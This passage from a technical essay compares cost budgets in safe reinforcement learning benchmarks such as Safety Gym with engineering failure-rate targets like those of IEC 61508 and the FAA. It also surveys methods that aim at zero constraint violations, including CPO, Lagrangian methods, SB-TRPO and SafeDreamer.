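The criterion is ten times looser than the ASIL D target, but it covers much more. The regulation distinguishes functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns dangers that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a missed pedestrian, fog, or foreseeable misuse. The footnote belongs to a rule on both and gives one aggregate figure, so if the driving software made a bad decision that killed someone, the death would count toward that figure. The ISO 26262 hardware calculation would not include that decision.

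### Random and systematic failures

Most of the other targets also leave software mistakes out of the calculation. IEC 61508 calls the failure of a part that wears out a random hardware failure. The moment of failure is unpredictable, but a large population of such parts fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and put into a formula. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as an error in the specification, design or software, and people can eliminate it only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. A note to the standard's definitions, discussed on an engineers' mailing list under the title *Systematic and random error in systems*, states that engineers can predict random hardware failure rates with reasonable accuracy but cannot do so for systematic failures, "by their very nature".

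In 2018, an experimental automated car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reports that the car had sensed her, but in the last five seconds before the crash its software kept changing its classification of what it had sensed. A failure rate calculated from worn-out sensors and broken chips would not have included this failure.

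Standards deal with systematic failures by prescribing how engineers work. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set numerical limits for random hardware failures and require rigorous development processes for systematic ones, which the failure-rate calculation excludes. A system has to satisfy both sets of requirements to reach a given SIL, so a low calculated failure rate cannot make up for careless software development.

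In aviation, the FAA similarly applies its probability values only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. Under its definitions, a design error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Engineers can find such errors in simple systems by exhaustive testing, but in complex systems they may be unable to list all the possible states, or there may be too many tests to run. In those cases, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned programme of writing down requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The programme must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

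So a flight computer can meet a target of $10^{-9}$ without anyone having estimated the probability that its program is wrong. This is reasonable when nobody knows how to estimate that probability. But engineers use judgment to decide which practices each level requires, and following SIL 4 practices does not give software a measured failure rate.

Some practitioners doubt that the line between random and systematic failures is in the right place. The consultancy exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* explains that the standards committees left systematic failures out of the rate because they thought a change in design or procedure could fix such a failure permanently. In a 2016 webinar, *All Systematic Failures are Random*, exida argued instead that any real failure may stop a safety system from doing its job, so companies should count every one until new records show that a change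 has eliminated that type. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, also found the definitions "more than a little mystifying" and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. Such a failure is surely random, even though nothing in the hardware has degraded.

### Whether a trained policy has a failure rate

A trained policy's errors closely fit the definition of systematic failure. Once training ends, the network's weights are fixed, so a policy that drives into a hazard from a certain position will usually do so again from the same position. Running the same policy on a second computer gives no protection against these errors, because both copies will make them together. On the traditional view, engineers should therefore examine how the policy was specified, built and checked instead of setting a numerical target.

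The case for a numerical rate is that the situations a policy meets vary randomly. The hazard robot gets a new random layout in every episode, and some share of those layouts will lead a given policy into a hazard, so even a deterministic policy has a definite probability of committing a violation in an episode. The same reasoning applies to a car that meets pedestrians, weather and other drivers in unpredictable combinations. The EU's footnote already relies on this reasoning, since a count of deaths per hour includes those caused by bad decisions as well as those caused by cracked sensors.

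The committees' argument for leaving out systematic failures may also not carry over to learned components. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code without touching the rest, but a neural network has no such line, so its developers have to retrain it, perhaps with extra examples of the situation it got wrong. Those examples can change its behaviour in other situations that it used to handle safely. This makes it hard for developers to promise that a failure has been "fixed permanently", and makes a count of failures over time more informative.

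A trained policy does seem to have a failure rate, provided that its environment stays the same. The more serious part of the objection is that the rate is hard to know. Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from the records of the parts, but a neural network has no parts with such records. They would have to estimate its rate by running the whole policy, which takes an impractical number of hours for targets near $10^{-9}$. The estimate would also hold only for conditions like those in the test. Wear rates also depend on conditions such as temperature, but engineers have long experience of how they vary.

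### Guidance on learned components

Official guidance on functional safety for AI is recent, and *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) still described it as limited. The main general document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. As a technical report, it gives advice but sets no requirements. Its text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid its use.

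TR 5469 sorts AI technology into classes according to how far existing methods can assure it. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple linear function whose parameters they set by hand. Class II covers technology for which existing standards are not enough, but additional design and testing methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no known set of methods can do so. A single system can span several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. For AI that forms part of a safety function or can affect one, the example classification allows learning only during development, so a policy in such a role would have to stop learning before it was used.

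TR 5469 leans cautiously towards allowing numerical failure rates. It describes extending statistical assumptions from random hardware failures to the operating environment as relatively novel but relevant to AI. If a core function cannot be proved correct, it suggests deriving an acceptable failure rate for that function from the goal for the whole system and justifying that rate. The target rate and the required confidence then determine the size of the test set. However, TR 5469 does not treat a good test result as sufficient, and it prefers a system that can tolerate a failure of the AI to one that relies only on improving the AI.

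The traditional alternative to assigning software a failure rate is careful development, which is harder to apply to machine learning. In ordinary safety software, engineers write a specification, trace each identified risk to a measure against it, and test each measure separately. In machine learning, the training data largely replace the specification. What a network learns from examples added to guard against one risk mixes with everything else it learns, so nobody can test the effect of those examples in isolation. The standards' development requirements therefore also have a gap, which remains even if no failure rate is assigned to the learned component.

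Ladkin is more sceptical about both approaches. He argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings nobody can analyse. He writes that statistical evaluation could work in theory but remains controversial for safety-related software. He also objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a source of predictions that other software consults, whereas a neural network in a flight controller can directly influence the commands to the aircraft. His examples are NASA's adaptive flight control experiments, which flew with human pilots on board, mostly over empty desert. This objection matters for reinforcement learning because a policy's output is an action. It weakens the advice on testing and supervision less, because that advice also covers systems that issue control commands.

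ISO and IEC have also worked on a technical specification, TS 22440, as a successor to TR 5469. It is meant to add requirements to the guidance. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has based its machine learning guidance on "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data selection, training and verification of the trained model.

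## The size of the gap on a common scale

Comparing a cost budget with an hourly failure-rate target requires the length of an episode in seconds. The conversion is simple, but it is harder to tell how much the result depends on its assumptions and whether a unit of cost is enough like a failure for the comparison to be meaningful.

### From steps to hours

Ray and colleagues give the length of an episode in steps, not seconds. zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, published a modified copy of Safety Gym's engine alongside a paper on training methods. By default, each control step in this copy contains 10 shorter steps of the physics simulator, MuJoCo, whose length is set separately. If each physics step lasts 0.002 seconds, MuJoCo's default, a control step lasts 0.02 seconds and the policy chooses 50 actions a second. This is a realistic rate for a small robot. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in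 *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, controlled a real remote-controlled race car at 60 actions a second.

On this assumption an episode lasts 20 seconds and an hour holds 180 episodes. For a budget $d$, an episode of $N$ steps and a control step of $\Delta t$ seconds,

$$\text{cost units per hour} = \frac{3600\,d}{N\,\Delta t} = \frac{3600 \times 25}{1000 \times 0.02} = 4500 .$$

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is $10^{-9}$ per hour. The budget allows 4.5 trillion times as many cost units per hour as this limit allows failures, a gap of 12 to 13 orders of magnitude.

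Dividing the FAA's rate of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour by 180 episodes per hour gives about $5.6 \times 10^{-12}$ failures per episode, or one failure in 180 billion episodes. Ray and colleagues trained their two simpler robots for 10 million steps, which is about 56 hours of simulated driving. A training run that averaged exactly the budget would include 250,000 unsafe steps. At the FAA's rate, about one run of this length in 18 million would contain a failure.

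The budget is also close to the cost of a policy trained without a safety constraint. The Safety Gym code lists the average cost of PPO, which ignores cost, on each of the 18 tasks. zifanwu's copy gives 53.1 per episode for the simplest robot on the easier constrained Goal task, or about 9,600 cost units an hour. Across all tasks, the averages range from 30.0 to 311.9, so meeting a budget of 25 means cutting the cost of an unconstrained policy by a factor of 1.2 to 12.5. The benchmark therefore separates good methods from poor ones within roughly the top order of magnitude of a scale that spans more than twelve orders of magnitude.

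### How much the assumptions matter

The figure of 4.5 trillion comes from counting each of the 25 cost units as a separate event. A robot that spends 25 steps crossing a hazard has arguably done one unsafe thing, and if each such crossing counts as one event, the budget allows 180 events an hour. In the most clustered case, a policy spends all 1,000 steps inside a hazard in one of every 40 episodes and commits no violations in the other 39. Its average cost is still 25, but it causes only 4.5 events an hour.

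The control step might also be longer. *CAL* takes its environments from *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which lengthened the simulator's time step and shortened the episodes to speed up training. The *CAL* code likewise stops Safety Gym episodes after 400 steps. If the control step grew in the same proportion, to 0.05 seconds, an episode would still last 20 seconds and a budget of 25 would still allow 4,500 units an hour, but each unit would represent two and a half times as much time in a hazard. Cost figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable even when the task has the same name.

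The table varies these assumptions and the target, which is the FAA's limit for major, hazardous or catastrophic conditions. The last three columns give the number of events the budget allows for each failure the target allows.

| How a policy uses its budget of 25 | Control step | Events per hour | Target $10^{-5}$ | Target $10^{-7}$ | Target $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 separate events in every episode | 0.02 s | 4,500 | 450 million | 45 billion | 4.5 trillion |
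| One event of 25 steps in every episode | 0.02 s | 180 | 18 million | 1.8 billion | 180 billion |
| One event of 1,000 steps in every 40th episode | 0.02 s | 4.5 | 450,000 | 45 million | 4.5 billion |
| 25 separate events in every episode | 1 s | 90 | 9 million | 900 million | 90 billion |
| One event of 25 steps in every episode | 1 s | 3.6 | 360,000 | 36 million | 3.6 billion |
| One event of 1,000 steps in every 40th episode | 1 s | 0.09 | 9,000 | 900,000 | 90 million |

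The ratios range from 9,000 to 4.5 trillion, a factor of 500 million, so quoting the largest as a measurement would be misleading. The ratio is still 9,000 if we assume a robot that acts only once a second, violations that are as clustered as possible, and a target meant for injuries rather than deaths.

The length of the control step matters least, since increasing it from 0.02 seconds to 1 second changes the result by a factor of 50. How violations cluster can change it by a factor of 1,000. The choice of target changes it by a factor of 10,000, and that choice depends on how much harm a violation represents.

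### From expected cost to the chance of a violation

A simple inequality connects a budget to the chance that a violation happens at all. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode, and suppose that costs are whole numbers, as they are by default in Safety Gym. An episode with a violation costs at least 1 and an episode without one costs 0. The average cost is therefore at least as large as the share of episodes that contain a violation:

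$$P(C \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[C] .$$

This is a special case of Markov's inequality. With a budget of 25, it guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most 25, which is true of any policy because no probability exceeds 1. The guarantee is informative only when the budget is below 1. A budget of 0.1 means that at most one episode in ten contains a violation, so the safety probability, the share of episodes completed without a violation, is at least 90%. The highway-driving tasks with a budget of 0.1 would have this guarantee if every unsafe step had a cost of at least 1. Guaranteeing the FAA's strictest target this way would require a budget of $5.6 \times 10^{-12}$.

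Graded costs weaken the bound that expected cost places on the probability of a violation. If the mildest violation has a cost of 0.01 instead of 1, that probability may be up to 100 times the expected cost. If violations can be arbitrarily mild, the expected cost gives no bound.

The exact relation is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = P(C \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[C \mid C \ge 1],$$

where the last factor is the average cost of those episodes that contain a violation. In a 1,000-step episode with costs of 0 or 1, that factor lies between 1 and 1,000. A policy that uses its whole budget of 25 therefore commits a violation in at least 2.5% of its episodes and possibly in all of them. The same uncertainty applies to lower scores. An average cost of 0.5 could come from a policy that briefly touches a hazard in half of its episodes, or from one that spends 500 steps in a hazard in one episode out of a thousand.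 Anyone who knew the last factor could work out the probability, but a benchmark score gives only the average.

If unsafe steps cluster within episodes, a very strict target allows a somewhat larger cost budget. If a typical bad episode had a cost of 10 units, an expected cost of $5.6 \times 10^{-11}$ would be low enough. Even if every bad episode were unsafe from start to finish, the budget would be only $5.6 \times 10^{-9}$.

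The constrained framework could express a requirement of this kind with little change. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost reaches some level, so setting that level to 1 would limit the probability of any violation. A designer could also keep the ordinary budget and assign a cost of 1 to the first violation in an episode and 0 to later ones, provided that the agent's state records whether a violation has already happened. The expected cost would then equal the probability of a violation. The gap therefore comes mostly from the limit chosen and from what the cost counts.

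#### What a high-probability guarantee covers

Some methods have a guarantee that is further from an engineering target than it sounds. Vignola and colleagues start from a rough model of how the robot moves and draw many random variants of that model. In each episode, the agent may use only a policy whose expected cost stays within a slightly tightened budget in every variant. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, all policies used during learning keep to the budget $d$ with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$.

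That probability concerns whether the whole procedure works, and $d$ is still an average. With whole-number costs, the chance of a violation in any one episode is at most $d + 2\delta$, so meeting the strictest aviation target through this guarantee would require both $d$ and $\delta$ to be around $10^{-12}$. By Vignola and colleagues' formula, lowering $\delta$ from 5% to one in a trillion takes only about nine times as many variants. But a tiny budget $d$ leaves almost no room for model error, so at least one variant has to match the real robot almost perfectly, and the number of variants needed to ensure this grows very steeply as $d$ shrinks. The formula covers the worst case, and they found that far fewer variants were enough in practice. They leave constraints that hold in each state, instead of on average, to future work.

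Their assumptions would also have to be extremely reliable. They assume, for example, that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that the robot's true behaviour lies within a known distance of the starting model. If an assumption has even a 1% chance of being false, a calculated failure probability of one in a trillion means little.

### Unsafe steps and accidents

A robot that drives into a hazard circle passes through undamaged, so this is not an accident. It can also incur a cost just by coming too close to a moving gremlin. OpenAI described unsafe behaviour in these tasks as "running into clutter". The FAA's strictest limit, by contrast, applies to conditions that would kill people. A cost unit seems closer to a car's wheel touching a lane marking than to a crash, and nobody expects drivers to limit such touches to one in a billion hours.

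This objection is correct, and it rules out reading the 4.5 trillion as a ratio of dangers. To rescue the budget as a safety standard, however, it needs a number. Let $q$ be the probability that one cost unit leads to a catastrophe. At 4,500 units an hour, the budget is compatible with the strictest target only if

$$4500\,q \le 10^{-9}, \quad\text{so}\quad q \le 2.2 \times 10^{-13},$$

or about 2 in 10 trillion. A robot would have to spend some 2,850 years inside hazards, on average, before it caused one catastrophe. For a target of $10^{-7}$ the figure is about 29 years, and for $10^{-5}$ it is 104 days.

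The last of these is conceivable if the hazard stands for a strip of warehouse floor that people occasionally cross and the robot is light and slow. Such a robot might well spend 104 days in the strip without injuring anyone. But that is because it is nearly harmless, so the target for catastrophic failures never applied to it.

For a machine that can kill, a chain of further events would have to reduce the probability of a death to 2 in 10 trillion per unsafe step. If a person is within reach in one unsafe step out of 1,000, an emergency stop then fails once in 10,000 times, and one contact in 1,000 is fatal, the probability is $10^{-10}$ per unsafe step, still about 450 times too high.

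In this example, almost all of the risk reduction would come from the emergency stop and from keeping people away. In the terms of IEC 61508, each unsafe step places a demand on the stop. A protection system that faces thousands of demands an hour does not count as low-demand, so the stop would need its own target for failures per hour. Training the policy to a cost of 25 instead of PPO's 53 would roughly halve the number of demands, which is useful but small on this scale.

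#### What would justify a discount

Engineers could justify a discount with evidence about the particular machine and its surroundings, such as the force of an impact at its top speed, tested failure rates for independent protections, or records of how many near misses end in injury. The benchmarks provide no such evidence. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" practical safety problems in robotics. Ji and colleagues describe hazards as areas that pose a risk but do not specify the kind or size of the risk.

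The Safety Gym engine includes a rudimentary measure of severity. It can assign a cost based on how fast a vase is moving, so a hard knock receives a higher cost than a nudge. But the default setting then converts any positive cost at a step to 1. Other software keeps this rule, including Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to a different training library.

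A single discount would also have to hold for every policy. Ray and colleagues assume something close to this when they argue for counting all costs during training because equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal risk. That is doubtful when one unit can stand for either a grazed hazard or a collision. Suppose two policies both average 25 units, but one only grazes hazards while the other grazes them for 24 steps and hits a moving object in one. If the collision is a million times as likely to hurt someone as a graze, the second policy is about 40,000 times as dangerous. Retraining can change this mix without changing the average cost, so a discount estimated for one policy may be badly wrong for the next.

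Better cost functions would reduce the problem. In the race-car experiment, Vignola and colleagues defined the cost as the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with a pile of tyres, a physical quantity that engineers could in principle combine with data on how impacts injure people. In OpenAI's example of a self-driving car, the designer limits collisions, which are accidents by any definition, so the objection about lane markings would no longer apply. Suppose that one collision in 1,000 is fatal. The EU's indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would then allow one collision in 10,000 hours, or about $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ per 20-second episode. A budget of 25 collisions per episode would be 45 million times too high.

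Even a good severity model would not make the two measures fully comparable, because most failure-rate targets exclude bad decisions by software, which account for nearly all of a policy's cost. The EU's criterion for automated vehicles includes such decisions, so it is the closest match.

Passing a benchmark is no evidence that a policy meets any of these targets, because an unstated assumption about severity would have to account for a gap of four to twelve orders of magnitude. The gap does not mean that a passing policy is trillions of times as dangerous as an airliner, since the events counted may differ in severity. The gap is also between two limits, and a policy can do much better than its limit.

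## What happens when training aims at zero cost

The simplest way to close the gap would be to set the cost budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero rules out violations. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that researchers should do this whenever a violation represents a catastrophe. In their view, a positive budget confuses the safety requirement with a training setting. The cost that learning needs in order to progress is unrelated to how much harm is acceptable, and they put it at around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a pushing task and well below 1 on speed-limit tasks.

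Standard training methods handle a budget of zero badly, though. They usually either miss it or get close by neglecting the task.

### Three meanings of "zero violation"

Papers that report "zero violation" can mean very different things by it.

In theoretical work, "zero violation" often means that the expected cost never exceeds the budget, even when that budget is above zero. A robot that spends 25 steps of every episode inside hazards has zero violation of a budget of 25. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) reaches this kind of result by solving a slightly tighter problem than the real one, so that learning errors don't push the cost over the budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses a margin that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root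 of the number of episodes, and proves that the total excess over the budget stays bounded with high probability.

Both approaches require that cost can fall below the budget. The proof of bounded violation needs the margin to become smaller than the gap between the budget and the cost of a safe reference policy. Halving that gap means the agent needs about four times as many episodes to meet this condition. If the budget is zero, there is no gap, because no policy can have a negative cost, and the condition never holds.

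In experiments, "zero violation" usually means that the average cost in testing was zero or close to it. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports "nearly zero-cost performance" on this basis, from ten test episodes per evaluation. The policy may still commit violations in episodes that the researchers did not run.

The strictest meaning is that the agent reaches no unsafe state, with probability one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, come closest to this with a change to the task itself. They add the unspent part of the budget, $z$, to what the policy observes. In the version they tested,

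$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t .$$

The agent earns its normal reward while $z$ is zero or more, but once $z$ falls below zero, every further step brings an infinite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for the changed task has a finite expected penalty, it keeps every episode within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so performs better. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the average cost, because episodes under the budget can no longer offset episodes over it. But a budget of 20 still allows 20 unsafe steps in every episode, and only a budget of $d = 0$ excludes unsafe states altogether.

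Training requires a finite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues use a large number in place of infinity. On a double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the budget, but that number rose somewhat at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large penalties disrupted training. The tests used budgets between 10 and 80, five seeds and mostly 100 episodes per policy. Every episode stayed within the budget on a simpler pendulum task, but a few exceeded it on Safety Gym.

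None of these tests used a budget of zero, where the method would lose its main advantage. The unspent budget would stay at zero until the first violation, so the policy would have no signal that a violation was near. The method would only impose a heavy penalty from the first violation until the end of the episode.

### Why the penalty can only rise

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. The agent first runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. The algorithm then changes the policy to increase the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the average cost, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current penalty per unit of cost. Finally, it adjusts the multiplier:

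$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

Here $J_c$ is the average cost per episode and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the budget is 25, an average cost of 60 raises the multiplier by 0.35, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The penalty can therefore adjust in both directions. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes a drawback of this. When the policy becomes safe, the multiplier falls, reward dominates again, and the policy may drift back across the limit.

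With a budget of zero, the term in brackets is the average cost, which is never negative, so the multiplier rises after every batch that contains a violation and never comes down. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because a multiplier that starts too high stays too high throughout training.

The multiplier also rises more slowly as the policy improves. With the same step size, an average cost of 60 adds 0.6 per update, but an average cost of 0.001 adds 0.00001. Frequent violations early in training can therefore leave a heavy penalty that never goes away, and rare violations later barely change it.

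In some tasks, no finite penalty gives zero cost anyway. Suppose a robot can accept a probability $p$ of one violation per episode and earns an extra reward of $\sqrt{p}$ for it, because the first small step towards a hazard saves the most time. With a penalty weight of $w$, it maximises $\sqrt{p} - wp$, and the best choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{4w^2}.$$

Raising the weight lowers the probability of a violation but never brings it to zero. A weight of 50 gives one violation in 10,000 episodes, and a weight of 5,000 gives one in 100 million.

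*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) proves that a large enough penalty leads to a solution of the constrained problem. The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the budget. No such policy exists when the budget is zero. A finite penalty may still work in a particular task, but the theorem no longer guarantees one. Most penalty methods react only after a policy exceeds the budget, while the paper's method also rewards a policy for staying below it. This incentive also cannot work when the budget is zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

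### How CPO gets stuck in recovery

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) looks for the best new policy $\pi$ close to the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad D(\pi_k, \pi) \le \delta .$$

$J_r$ is the expected reward, and $D$ measures how much the two policies differ in their choice of actions. The limit $\delta$ keeps each change small because the algorithm estimates the effects of a change from the old policy's episodes, and these estimates become unreliable for a very different policy. If no policy within this limit meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost as much as it can and ignores reward.

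An agent with a budget of zero needs recovery whenever no policy within reach is perfectly safe. On a hard task, that may be most of the training run, whereas an agent with a budget of 25 may need recovery only occasionally.

Wagner and colleagues show with a small example that this can permanently lower the reward. An agent can enter a room or stay outside. In the room, one action safely earns a reward and the other may incur a cost. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action. But early in training the agent sometimes takes the unsafe action, so entering adds to the expected cost. A recovery step therefore never makes the agent more likely to enter. An agent that starts out entering half the time will never enter more often than that, so it earns at most half the reward of the best policy.

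They found signs of the same behaviour on a harder task, in which a car earns reward by driving in circles. For each update, they measured the angle between the change in the policy and the direction that would increase reward fastest. At 90 degrees, an update does not change reward, to a first approximation. CPO's updates were mostly at about 90 degrees or more, which suggests that it spent much of its time in recovery.

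### The first attempts at a budget of zero

Standard methods had already failed to reach zero cost in experiments from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym. The average cost fell to about 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but neither method reached zero when the budget was zero, even after its results had stopped improving.

He and colleagues then tried negative budgets, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations with a budget of −0.1 and reached zero in their measurements with −1, but lost a lot of reward. A negative budget puts CPO in recovery at every update, so each update is aimed only at reducing cost. PPO-Lagrangian did not improve, since the lower budget only adds a little more to the multiplier at each update.

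*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader comparison of seven safe reinforcement learning methods and an unconstrained one. The benchmark has 72 predefined combinations of robot, task and obstacles, and Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for every safe method. The safe methods reduced cost compared with unconstrained training, but they concluded that the Lagrangian methods, CPO and a variant of CPO all had difficulty reaching zero. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest and gave up reward when necessary. CPO kept more reward but was less safe, especially with robots that have many joints.

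In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the same choice between a policy that stops improving and one that exceeds the limit, and they attribute it to the length of the episodes. In an episode with thousands of steps, a single mistake exceeds a budget of zero, and the total cost does not identify which action was the mistake.

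### A training rule designed for zero cost

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO, short for safety-biased trust region policy optimisation, to avoid CPO's recovery steps. At each update, the algorithm estimates the largest cost reduction possible within the permitted change of policy. It then requires only a fixed fraction $\beta$ of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward:

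$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big),$$

where $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost within reach. Suppose the current policy has an average cost of 40 and the lowest cost within reach is 36. In recovery, CPO would aim for 36. With $\beta = 0.75$, the value in the main experiments, SB-TRPO aims for 37 or less and picks the policy with the highest reward among those that qualify. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives CPO again.

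In practice, the algorithm calculates two candidate steps, one that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, and blends them. If the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4, lowering the cost by 3 requires one sixth of the reward step and five sixths of the cost step. Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact form of the rule converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest reward available at that cost, in problems with finitely many states and actions. The proof does not cover the robot experiments, because those tasks have continuous states and the algorithm has to estimate its steps from a limited number of episodes.

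The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten earlier ones, each given a cost budget of zero, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Five of these are navigation tasks at the highest difficulty level. Each training run lasted 20 million steps and was repeated with five seeds. The paper reports the average cost and the safety probability.

| Task | SB-TRPO: safety probability | SB-TRPO: average cost | SB-TRPO: average reward | CPO: safety probability | CPO: average cost | CPO: average reward |
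|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.99 | 0.28 | 7.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 0.79 | 8.0 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 0.71 | 14 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 4.2 | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 0.68 | 18 | 2.4 | 0.86 | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 0.66 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.82 | 13 | −0.89 |
| Hopper Velocity | 1.0 | 0.00028 | 860 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 | 0.87 | 49 | 0.99 | 0.016 | −3.8 |

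"Point" is a simple robot that can turn and move forwards or backwards, and "Car" has two driven wheels. The last two tasks have speed limits. SB-TRPO's safety probability of 1.0 on Hopper Velocity is rounded, since its average cost was slightly above zero. CPO did equally well there, so a new method was not needed for that task.

The Goal tasks are much harder. On Point Goal, 32% of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation. Dividing the average cost by that share gives the average cost of an unsafe episode:

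$$\frac{18}{1 - 0.68} \approx 56 .$$

A typical unsafe episode therefore had dozens of unsafe steps, while most episodes had none. The average of 18 would fall within the usual budget of 25, even though almost a third of episodes were unsafe. If an episode lasts 20 seconds, as assumed earlier, that is about 58 unsafe episodes an hour.

CPO reached a safety probability of 0.86 on Point Goal, but its average reward was negative, so on balance the robot moved away from the goal. Among the other methods, higher safety also generally came with lower reward. FOCOPS earned a reward of 6.5, the highest after CUP, with a safety probability of 0.34. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.79 with a reward of 0.11, close to what the robot would earn by doing nothing. The safest method, a variant of CPO called C-TRPO, reached 0.88 with a reward of −2.5. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise than most of these, but on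 this task no method combined useful reward with a safety probability near 1.

A perfectly safe policy exists for these tasks. Huang and colleagues note that the robot starts each episode in a safe place, so it could avoid every violation by standing still. CPO and C-TRPO did worse than a motionless robot on both reward and cost. Their failure to reach zero cost must therefore come from the training, not from an impossible constraint.

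Part of it may come from how Wagner and colleagues measured the results. They took the scores from the latest 50 episodes during training, when the policy still adds random variation to its actions. The spread of this variation is the same beside a hazard as in open space. A separate test without it might give better scores. Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse cost signals and noisy estimates limit all the methods, and they recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the robot is running.

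The results for CPO also differ from those in *GUARD*, where Zhao and colleagues found that CPO kept its reward at the expense of safety. Wagner and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the navigation tasks, though the two groups used different code and tasks. Whichever result is more typical, a method that behaves so differently between set-ups is hard to rely on for safety.

Relaxing the budget did not help much. When Wagner and colleagues gave the earlier methods a budget of 15, the policies on the easier tasks became much less safe with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. Changing $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 in SB-TRPO similarly traded safety against reward.

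### Lower costs with a learned model

SafeDreamer's average cost is much closer to zero. It first learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the robot's situation will develop and what rewards and costs will follow. One version uses this model to plan before every action. It simulates many short sequences of actions, excludes those with a predicted cost above the limit, and searches the rest for the highest reward. If too few sequences are within the limit, it searches for the lowest cost instead. A faster version uses simulated sequences of 15 steps to train an ordinary policy, with a Lagrangian penalty on predicted cost.

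Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the robot sees only camera images. After 2 million training steps, the faster version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a learned model, with 94.3% less cost. On the easier Goal and Push tasks, it matched the reward of DreamerV3, the unconstrained method on which it is based, with almost no cost. This is good evidence that an agent can sometimes keep cost low without giving up on the task, and that training can improve on the poor results of CPO and the Lagrangian methods.

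SafeDreamer's result is weaker evidence about rare violations. Each score comes from ten episodes of 1,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. A policy that commits a violation in one episode out of 50 would complete a ten-episode test without a violation about 80% of the time. SafeDreamer also depends on the accuracy of its model. Its ability to reduce cost changed considerably when Huang and colleagues varied the model's size and how they trained it.

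More recent results on Safety Gym do not reach zero either. *RECREG* (2026) compares four methods on the easier Point Goal task, with five seeds each. DreamerV3 had a violation rate of 0.056, and an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a further penalty term to the usual one, had 0.011. Two methods with shields, which check actions while the agent is running, had rates of 0.005 and 0.004 but earned less reward. If these rates are shares of steps, DreamerV3 had about 56 unsafe steps per 1,000 and the shielded methods had four or five. The DreamerV3 figure would fit the average cost of 53 that PPO has on a similar task.

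### How the learning signal disappears

Training reduces violations by learning from them. The better it works, the fewer violations there are to learn from.

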